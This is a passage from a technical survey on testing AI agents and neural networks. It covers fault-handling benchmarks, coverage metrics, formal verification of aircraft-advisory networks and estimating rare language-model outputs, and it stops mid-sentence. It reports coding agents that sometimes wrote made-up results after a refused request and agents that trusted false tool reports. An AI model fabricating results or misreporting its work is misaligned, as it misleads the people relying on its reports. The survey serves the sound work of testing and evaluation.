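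Newer models still have trouble with silent faults. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and two DeepSeek models. In one test, an airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not, and agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation again in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once, while GPT-5.6 Terra relied on it in all 25 of its runs. In another test, the tool moved a return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Every model used the impossible date in all 149 runs, although the correct outbound date was in the same record.

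None of these studies tested the strongest models available by December 2026, so their failure rates may be out of date. The large difference between the two versions of GPT-5.6 is a good reason to test each model separately.

### The same error in a different place

Even the position of an error message can matter. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied this with 13 open models that have between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some of their errors were ones that the agent could not fix, such as a missing permission, so the right response was to stop and tell the user. Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently depending on how it received the error:

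| How the model received the error | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|
| As an ordinary tool response | 95% |
| In a note added to the user's earlier message, with the failed call removed | 2% |
| In a note in a new user message, with the failed call kept | 100% |

The two notes had identical wording, including advice not to retry. Most other models were less sensitive, and the average difference between the two notes almost disappeared without the two Llama models that had this problem. But developers do not know in advance which models have this weakness, and an agent that passes a fault test could start to fail after an update to the software that formats its conversations.

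Woo and colleagues ran a small test with a coding agent, using the format that kept the failed call. When a service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the added note. Without the note, it reported the problem in only 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another, and sometimes wrote a file of made-up results. These percentages are rough because each model had only six tasks.

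### What a passed test proves

The earlier test makes `fetch_limit` time out. If the handler then returns the correct value of 400, it will do so every time it runs with the same input, tables and settings. One run is therefore enough to check that case, but it doesn't test the others.

An agent can give different results on identical runs. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and turning that randomness off does not make them fully repeatable, because small rounding differences can depend on server load. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with randomness off where the model allowed it, and found that agents often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Mazumder and Lia got identical results when they repeated 36 scenarios. But Llama, without any fix, passed eight of the ten server-error scenarios in their main comparison and only five in their test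 of fixes.

Woo and colleagues used specialised software that makes a model's output repeatable, and their runs matched exactly. But this shows only that one conversation always leads to the same result. A small change to the conversation can still change the outcome, as it did when they moved the error message.

Developers can make some decisions repeatable to test by moving them from the model into ordinary code. A single test can then show that the program retries after a particular timeout or rejects a record dated last year. Soteria's runtime check likewise applies the same rules to every proposed call. For decisions left to the model, developers need statistical evidence from many runs.

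### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose an agent handles faults correctly in 300 independent runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the agent encounters 100 such faults a day, it could still mishandle one a day on average. An agent that mishandles one fault in 200 has about a 22% chance of passing all 300 runs.

Repeating the same few tasks provides less evidence than testing new ones. When Kaynar and colleagues compared refusals with partial data, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after a refusal in 81 runs, three on each of 27 tasks. If all 81 runs were independent, the upper bound on its rate of fabrication after a refusal would be about 4%. If the three runs on each task always gave the same result, there would be only 27 independent observations, and the bound would be about 11%.

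The bound also applies only to the mix of tasks, prompts and faults in the test. If testers spread 300 runs evenly over nine faults, each fault gets about 33 runs and has an upper bound of about 9%. An agent could therefore have a good overall result and still handle truncated files badly.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to estimate how often an agent will reach a situation that did not appear in earlier conversations. The count of successful runs has to start again when the mix of tasks changes, and developers should also restart it after changing the model, its instructions or the way it receives errors. If an agent fails on run 250 and they fix the problem, the first 249 successes cannot count towards the 300 runs needed for the new version.

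## Coverage measures for neural networks

Unlike an ordinary program, a neural network has no separate code for its rare behaviour. Its developers write a short general program, and training sets the thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the program does with each input. Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage by counting how many of the network's internal units the tests activate. The evidence that these counts help to find faults is weak. Aviation researchers are working on an alternative that measures how much of a system's operating conditions the tests cover.

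### Why one input can cover the code

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. In many networks it then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. In outline, the code for a layer looks like this:

```
for neuron in layer:
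    total = weighted_sum(neuron, inputs)
    if total > 0:
        output[neuron] = total
    else:
        output[neuron] = 0
```

A network with 10,000 neurons evaluates this one decision 10,000 times for each input. If some totals are positive and others negative, a single input covers both branches. It also achieves MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, in most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that the branches in such code depend mostly on the size of the network, which is the same for every input.

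### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of tests and *t* the threshold, it is

|{*n* ∈ N : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* ∈ T}| / |N|.

They illustrate the need for it with a network that tells cars from faces. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. The network might mistake a clown with a red nose for a car, and ordinary tests would probably not include a clown. But neuron coverage does not require one either. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red neuron, so both count as covered even though no test has activated them together.

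Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons and one input, where coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

Later measures divide up a neuron's behaviour more finely or look at several neurons together:

| Measure | What the tests must do |
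|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push each neuron's output above a threshold |
| Multisection coverage | Reach every section of the range each neuron showed in training |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron's output outside that range |
| Sign-sign coverage | Show that a neuron in one layer can switch a neuron in the next |
| Neural Coverage | Make the outputs in each layer vary as much as possible |

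### MC/DC for neurons

Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC to networks. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is negative if its total is below zero, and positive otherwise. Two tests cover a pair of neurons, one in each layer, if

- the condition neuron changes sign between the tests,
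- no other neuron in its layer changes sign, and
- the decision neuron changes sign.

Part of a small network from their paper shows how this works. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and three condition neurons with the totals

A = 4*x* + *y*, B = −2*y*, C = −*x* + *y*.

After ReLU has replaced any negative values with zero, the decision neuron calculates D = 2A − 7B + C. The table gives each total before ReLU:

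| Test | *x*, *y* | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0, −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0, −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Tests 1 and 2 cover the pair A and D because A and D change sign from one test to the other, while B and C do not. B has the same value in both tests, and C passes on zero in both, so A must have caused the change in D.

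Tests 3 and 4, which are Sun and colleagues' own example, cover the same pair, but here D turns negative because of B, not A. B rises from 0 to 2, and if it had stayed at 0, D would have fallen only to 0, which counts as positive. The definition ignores this rise because B's sign stays the same. In the pump example, a condition held fixed could not change at all, but a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a great deal. A covered pair therefore does not prove that one neuron affected the other independently.

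Sun and colleagues define three further criteria, which count large changes in value as well as changes of sign. They tested all four on ten small networks that recognised handwritten digits. For each pair, their software started from a known image and searched for the most similar image that would cover the pair. It achieved between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs contained an *adversarial example*, an input with a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer. The search favoured very similar images, as attackers do when looking for adversarial examples, so the coverage criterion may not be the only reason the tests found them.

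The number of neuron pairs grows quickly with layer size. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs between them. For a large image network, Sun and colleagues tested a random sample of 2,000 pairs of neuron groups instead of pairs of single neurons.

### Full coverage from 25 images

Sun and colleagues also found that neuron coverage was too easy to achieve. Odena and Goodfellow report that 25 randomly chosen test images brought a digit-recognition network close to 100% neuron coverage. A tester who relied on this measure would have had almost no reason to try more images.

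Larger networks can have the same problem. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, with a threshold of zero, standard test images covered every neuron in both a small digit network and ResNet20, a deeper network for colour photographs. The versions of MC/DC were the hardest to satisfy. A demanding criterion leaves room for more tests, but that alone does not show that the extra tests find more faults.

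### Higher coverage with fewer defects

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage makes tests better. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewarded activity in more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks. Six of the networks classified digits or small photographs, and two steered a car.

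They then compared neuron coverage with the share of images that made each network fail. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, while 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results. In 21, higher coverage was associated with a narrower spread of answers from the network.

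Some of the loss may have come from giving the attack a second goal that competed with the first. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, because software can raise coverage with images that are unrealistic and no better at exposing failures. They do not conclude that the measure is useless.

### A measure that falls when tests are added

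*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) blamed the weakness of earlier measures partly on thresholds, which reduce a continuous output to "covered" or "not covered". It proposed a similarly named replacement, *Neural Coverage*, which measures how widely the outputs spread.

For a single neuron, Neural Coverage is the variance of its output, the average squared distance from the mean. For a layer of *m* neurons it also includes the covariances, which describe how pairs of neurons vary together:

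(1/*m*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ)|.

The results for all the layers are then added together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this value can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Two more tests give +5 and −5, so the variance becomes

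(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

The larger suite scores 37.5% lower even though it contains every test in the smaller one. In ordinary software, adding a test cannot reduce coverage.

The remedy proposed with Neural Coverage is to ignore any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the tester discards +5 and −5 and reports 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled standard image sets 20 times and found that order alone could lower the result by up to 10.42%.

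They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every case, so the result reflected little of the rest of the network. Neural Coverage has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide test-generation software, where a higher number is enough to choose one input over another.

### Harmless typing errors and wrong answers

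Most of this research used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models, the type behind current chatbots, but its models, such as BERT and Llama-2, are old and small.

For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two sets of altered copies. The changes left the model's answer the same in one set ("How" became "Htow") and changed it in the other ("medicine" became "medicwne"). If coverage reflected errors, the second set should have increased it much more than the first.

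It added only 0.32% more. For models that generate text one word at a time, for example, the harmless copies raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the copies that caused errors raised it by 22.1. The widest gap was for neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75, which rose by 1.9 points with the harmless copies and 4.1 with the copies that caused errors. Coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. Many of the differences between the two kinds of copies were statistically significant, but they were too small to help a tester judge whether a suite would expose errors.

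Ren and colleagues left out sign-sign coverage because it would have taken too long to calculate. The amount of computation grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons. Their results therefore don't show how well MC/DC for neurons would work on language models.

### The case for measuring neurons

Defenders of these measures can argue that coverage is meant to show how varied the tests are, not to identify wrong answers, and that varied tests have more chances to trigger a fault.

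Ren and colleagues found support for this by comparing the original texts with suites made from slightly altered copies of a small sample. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, the measures ranked the suites in the expected order of diversity. In 30 of 33, the measures were higher for a suite with two classes of text than for an equally large suite with one. A developer who can label only a few texts might use coverage to choose a more balanced set.

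The first of these results is less secure than it looks. Ren and colleagues' test, taken from the research that introduced Neural Coverage, assumes that altered copies of a few inputs must be less diverse than the full set. Kim and colleagues dispute this assumption. They found that altered copies of 100 photographs from different groups produced almost the same spread of neuron activity as the full set, although copies of 100 photographs from a single group did not.

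Testing software can also use coverage to choose which inputs to alter further. Ren and colleagues altered texts at random and found that 1,589 of 10,000 changed the model's answer. When they kept any text that raised neuron coverage as a starting point for more changes, the number rose only to 1,604. With three coverage measures combined, it reached 2,045, and calculating the coverage took about four and a half minutes. This is more encouraging than the result from Harel-Canada and colleagues, perhaps because coverage here only helped to choose starting points and did not change the objective of an attack.

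Pei and colleagues wrote software that looked for images that activated new neurons and also made several similar networks disagree. The disagreement served as a test oracle, so the images needed no human labels. The software found thousands of errors, including a self-driving network that turned left correctly in one image but steered into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Since the software searched for disagreement as well as coverage, these results do not show how much coverage contributed.

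Odena and Goodfellow provide an example closer to a rare branch. They trained a digit-recognition network whose code deliberately included poor arithmetic. The network was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset caused a numerical error. Their tool, TensorFuzz, made random changes to images and kept those that produced a pattern of neuron outputs far from any it had recorded. It quickly found images that made the calculation return "not a number". That result is wrong for any image, so no one had to judge the network's answers.

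For most faults in a network, a gap in neuron coverage gives an engineer little to act on. Unlike a missed branch in the pump program, an inactive neuron has no requirement to check it against, and it may not matter whether any test activates it. *RACC* (2026) proposes measuring only the internal patterns in a language model that relate to safety, arguing that counting every neuron equally adds noise. This would make a gap easier to interpret if the chosen patterns do correspond to dangerous behaviour.

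### Dividing up the operating conditions

A tester can also measure coverage outside the network. The *operational design domain* is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain speeds, distances and types of weather. The method goes as follows:

1. List the quantities that describe the domain, with their ranges.
2. Divide each range into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell.
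3. Remove the cells that cannot occur or have no bearing on safety.
4. Sort the existing tests into the remaining cells and calculate the share that contain at least one test.
5. Write new tests for the empty cells, and repeat until none are left.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied this to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by changing height. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, started with five quantities:

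| Quantity | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative height of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The full set has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies level and stopped distinguishing between kinds of previous advice, which left 192,000 cells.

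They then removed cells in which the aircraft could not come dangerously close in time. They counted a vertical gap of 100 feet or less as dangerous. At 3,200 feet per minute, a pilot can close about 53 feet per second, so with τ seconds left the largest gap that matters is

*h*(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

Ten seconds before closest approach, the limit is 633 feet, so they removed the cells with larger gaps. At about 26 seconds or more before closest approach, the limit is the full 1,500 feet and the rule removes nothing. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

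The 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier projects reached only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations to cover the domain, so the low figure does not indicate a fault in VerticalCAS. The measurement is useful because it lists the 74,415 empty cells. Each one describes a situation that an engineer can simulate, such as an aircraft 300 feet above with ten seconds to go, which is far more useful than the index of an inactive neuron.

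### Cells that may have been removed too soon

Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction is conservative and discards no combination relevant to safety. This claim holds for a narrower problem than the one a pilot faces. Most of the reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came from simplifying two quantities, and only the last step removed cells as unreachable or harmless.

In real encounters, the other aircraft may also be climbing or descending. If both can move at 3,200 feet per minute, a gap of 1,167 feet, nearly twice the limit used in the study, could become dangerous within ten seconds. Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust the formula for this, but the adjustment would bring back many of the excluded cells. The coverage measure also ignores previous advice, which VerticalCAS uses to avoid giving contradictory advice. A cell counts as covered after a test with any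 one of the nine kinds of previous advice, so the other eight can go untested there.

The rule about aircraft moving apart depends on their continuing to do so. If a pilot is descending away from an aircraft above and VerticalCAS wrongly advises a climb, the advice would create the danger in a cell that the study had removed as harmless.

For other systems, engineers may not have a physical formula and have to estimate from data which combinations occur. Stefani and colleagues would let them drop very unlikely cells if the authorities agree. Dropping these cells saves work but requires more caution than removing impossible ones, because ordinary testing already misses the unlikely combinations.

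### What one test per cell leaves unknown

Each cell in the VerticalCAS study spans 30 feet of height, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second. Stefani and colleagues state clearly that a single test anywhere inside a cell counts as covering it, whether or not the advice was correct. In Voas's model, such a test achieves execution but may not reveal a fault.

Checking the advice would help, but each test checks only one point in a cell. If the network gives wrong advice in a tenth of a cell, one random test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Finding it with 95% probability takes 29 tests per cell, or about 2.2 million for all 76,416 cells. That is feasible in a simulator, but a fault confined to a thousandth of a cell would require about 100 times as many. A proof can cover every point in a cell at once, if the network is small enough to analyse.

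The number of cells is a bigger problem for systems with more inputs. If a camera-based system had five more quantities, such as brightness and visibility, with ten intervals each, the 76,416 cells would become 7.6 billion. Stefani and colleagues suggest combining related quantities, such as by treating the type and intensity of rain or snow as one condition. They did not need this for VerticalCAS, so the study does not show how well it works. Like written requirements, the method also misses any condition nobody thought to list, such as glare on a wet runway.

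### Aviation rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes coverage of the operating conditions in what it calls *learning assurance*, the evidence that developers used suitable data and trained and checked a network properly. As Stefani and colleagues explain, EASA's guidance suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions, or cells, and examining the data in each. Under Objective DM-08, the test data must cover the entire ODD thoroughly enough, but developers have to work out how thorough that is. Stefani and colleagues take the objective to mean covering every relevant cell, which is stricter than the wording requires.

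In an earlier report, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace used a looser check. According to Stefani and colleagues, they compared mission types with operating environment types and judged by eye whether the examples were spread well enough. In 2025 EASA proposed more formal rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has so far handled machine learning case by case, including a cruise-level function from Collins. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been developing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first release is planned to cover only the two lower assurance levels, so it would exclude Level A software, for which DO-178C requires MC/DC.

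## Proofs and probability estimates for rare neural-network behaviour

Researchers can analyse a neural network's branches, much as symbolic execution does for ordinary programs, to prove that the network behaves correctly for every input in a region. This is practical when the network is small or the region is narrow. For language models, researchers have instead developed ways to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a sample.

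### Each ReLU unit as a branch

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it acts as a two-way branch. Once each unit's branch is known, the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, which is easy to analyse. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units, which is the same path explosion that occurs in symbolic execution.

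Verifiers avoid most of the patterns by calculating bounds on the output and splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose. A network with two units is small enough to work by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The aim is to prove that y stays below 1.5.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | At most 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | At most 1 |
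| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | At most 1 |

The bound of 2 in the first row is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. It adds the maximum of each unit, but the units can't both reach 1, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Splitting the range at x = 0 gives a bound of 1 on each half, and the halves cover the whole range, so y is always below 1.5. The true maximum is also 1, at both ends of the range.

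A single split settled both units. Even after the split, the bounds would not have proved that y stays below 0.9, and testing x = 1 would have given a counterexample.

Many current tools use tighter bounds. When a unit's input z lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output never rises above a straight line:

ReLU(z) ≤ *u*(z − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so the proof needs no split. This works because the lines depend on x, which the simple ranges discard. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the real outputs accumulate from layer to layer, and the tools still have to split.

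### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their tool extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve sets of linear constraints. It gives every unit a tentative value, then repairs the values that break the ReLU rule one at a time. It splits the problem into cases for a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

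Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. The prototype's designers had replaced a 2 GB table of advice with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

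One of the ten properties concerns an aircraft that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and approaching nearly head-on. If both aircraft are flying fast enough, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested in a total of just under eight hours. It needed 52,080 splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

One of the harder properties limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days and timed out on the other four.

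Reluplex also found a real fault in one network. When the previous advice was a weak left turn and the aircraft were far apart vertically, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or report no conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the property had not allowed for the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. None of the ten properties required that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how the aircraft move.

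### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare neural-network verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem specifies a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

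The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten original properties | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence's variations | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
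| VGGNet16, for photographs | 138 million | Same label after small changes to a given image | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after changing any pixels by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex had averaged about 2.7 hours per proof of the score limit, though it ran on different hardware.

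The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, so most units cannot switch. The transformers are far smaller, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and their set of problems excludes the easy ones. In the text problems, a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

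### Errors in the verifiers

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. They accept the claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The total of 1,135 includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false claims, so it does not show how many proofs were false. Agate accounted for 955 because of a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

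The transformer problems show that the competition's rules can do little about a doubtful proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, but the problem setters had already removed most images with easily found counterexamples. The competition therefore could not establish whether all of ACT's proofs were correct.

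Rounding can also cause errors, because computers store most numbers only approximately. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's arithmetic did not guarantee correct proofs. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly, but they still ran the network with ordinary rounded arithmetic. Results very close to a limit can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

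Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, like those written for Rocq and Lean.

### From aircraft distances to pedestrians

A proof requires someone to write down a region of inputs and a property. This is easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs are five measured quantities. An expert can specify a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, for example, and every combination of values in the stated ranges describes a possible encounter.

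The requirement "recognise every pedestrian" is not a formal specification, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. An exact test for that set could be used in place of the network.

Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, such as that an object detector still finds the same object after any sufficiently small change to a given image. One set of problems in the competition tests this property on a small detector that reads images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved it for 66 of 72 cases. If the image shows a person, the proof does not cover a photograph of someone else, or of the same person in different clothes.

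Another set of problems describes each image with only five numbers. From these, a generator network draws a vehicle on a road, using one number for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier analyses both networks together to check that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The winner proved this for 8 of 21 small input regions and found counterexamples for 12. A similar method might work for pedestrians, but the proof would cover only pictures that the generator can draw, so it would not cover a person in a wheelchair if the generator never draws one.

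### NASA's runway study

Researchers sometimes use "formal verification" to mean checking a network's outputs in particular scenarios. Razzaghi, Memarzadeh and Kalyanam (2025), in *Formal Verification of a Machine Learning Tool for Runway Configuration Assistance*, studied a tool developed at NASA that suggests which runways an airport should use. They simulated winds at three large US airports and used model checking to test the tool's suggestions against safety limits on crosswind and tailwind.

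In the simulated scenarios, 70% of the suggestions met the criteria in worst-case winds, and 94% did in winds based on historical data. Unlike Reluplex, the method did not analyse the network's internal calculations to cover every wind in a range, so it could miss a bad suggestion for a wind that the simulation did not produce.

The study was still useful because an airport needs to know about a 6% failure rate in realistic winds before relying on the tool. The worst-case figure is harder to interpret because in some extreme winds there may be no choice of runways that meets the limits.

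### Estimating an output too rare to sample

When a proof is out of reach, it may still be possible to estimate how often a failure would occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. Given a distribution D of input texts, they wanted the probability that the model M would choose a particular token *t* next:

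Pr[M(x) = *t*], where x is drawn from D.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on small models with one, two or four layers, using eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words. The chosen tokens have probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs gave the true values. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of seeing a token with a probability of 1 in 100 million.

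*Importance sampling* draws inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then corrects for this bias. If *p*(x) is an input's original probability and *q*(x) is its new one, each sample that produces the token counts as *p*(x)/*q*(x) instead of 1. The estimate is the average over all samples.

For example, suppose only one input triggers the output, and it has a probability of 1 in a million. A tester increases that probability to one half when sampling. Each success then counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. About half of the samples succeed, so the average is close to 1 in a million, even with only a few hundred samples.

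The tester has to find the trigger first. Wu and Hilton's methods search for promising inputs by calculating how changes to each token would affect the model's score for *t*. If the search misses every trigger, the estimate is zero. If it finds only one of two equally likely triggers, the estimate is half the true probability.

Their other approach does not need to find a trigger. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) records the model's internal values just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into two parts, *a* and *b*, and recombines every *a* with every *b*. From *n* runs this produces *n*² artificial records, and the estimate is

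(number of pairs for which *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* produces *t*) / *n*².

With 65,536 runs, that is about 4.3 billion pairs, enough to register an event with a probability of 1 in a billion.

QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but its calculation ensures only that they are uncorrelated. In the ReLU example, if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x and y are uncorrelated even though x determines y. Recombining them could pair x = 0.9 with y = 0.1, which never happens. QLD can likewise create impossible combinations and count some of them as rare outputs.

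Importance sampling gave better estimates than QLD overall, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because an input that triggers dangerous behaviour may be too hard to find. They also suggest training a model to reduce its estimated probability of a bad output, which could work even if no one has found an input that causes it.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

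Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It gives each set of internal values a score for how close it comes to producing the target token. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasingly high scores, ending at the one that produces the token, then

Pr(token) = Pr(reach L₁) × Pr(reach L₂ | reached L₁) × …

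At each level, the method discards the records that fall short and copies the rest. It then makes small random changes to the copies, keeping them above the current level, so that the sample includes new values. If one in ten records passes each of seven levels, the probability of passing all seven is 1 in 10 million, but the method never has to observe an event rarer than one in ten.

The changes have to follow the distribution of internal values that real inputs produce. Parulekar and Liu fit an approximation to that distribution, so the estimate can be wrong if the approximation is inaccurate for extreme values. The method may also reach internal values that no text would produce.

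Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

On this measure, a perfect estimate scores zero, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. QLD can therefore score better than the new method, because it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods scored nearly the same on the two-layer model. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer QLD, since overestimating their probability is safer than underestimating it.

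Wu and Hilton's formula is also undefined when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known answers. Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer would not have those answers in practice, and propose a score that stays finite at zero. Both studies used small models, so neither shows how well these methods work on current chatbots.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

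*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers larger models and more realistic failures, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The goal was to predict the risk from many queries after testing far fewer.

A model can refuse a harmful request nearly every time and still have a small chance of complying. Jones and colleagues measure this chance for each query and call it the *elicitation probability*. A thousand refusals then provide a thousand different numbers, where an ordinary test would record only a thousand passes. The method looks at how the highest of these numbers grow:

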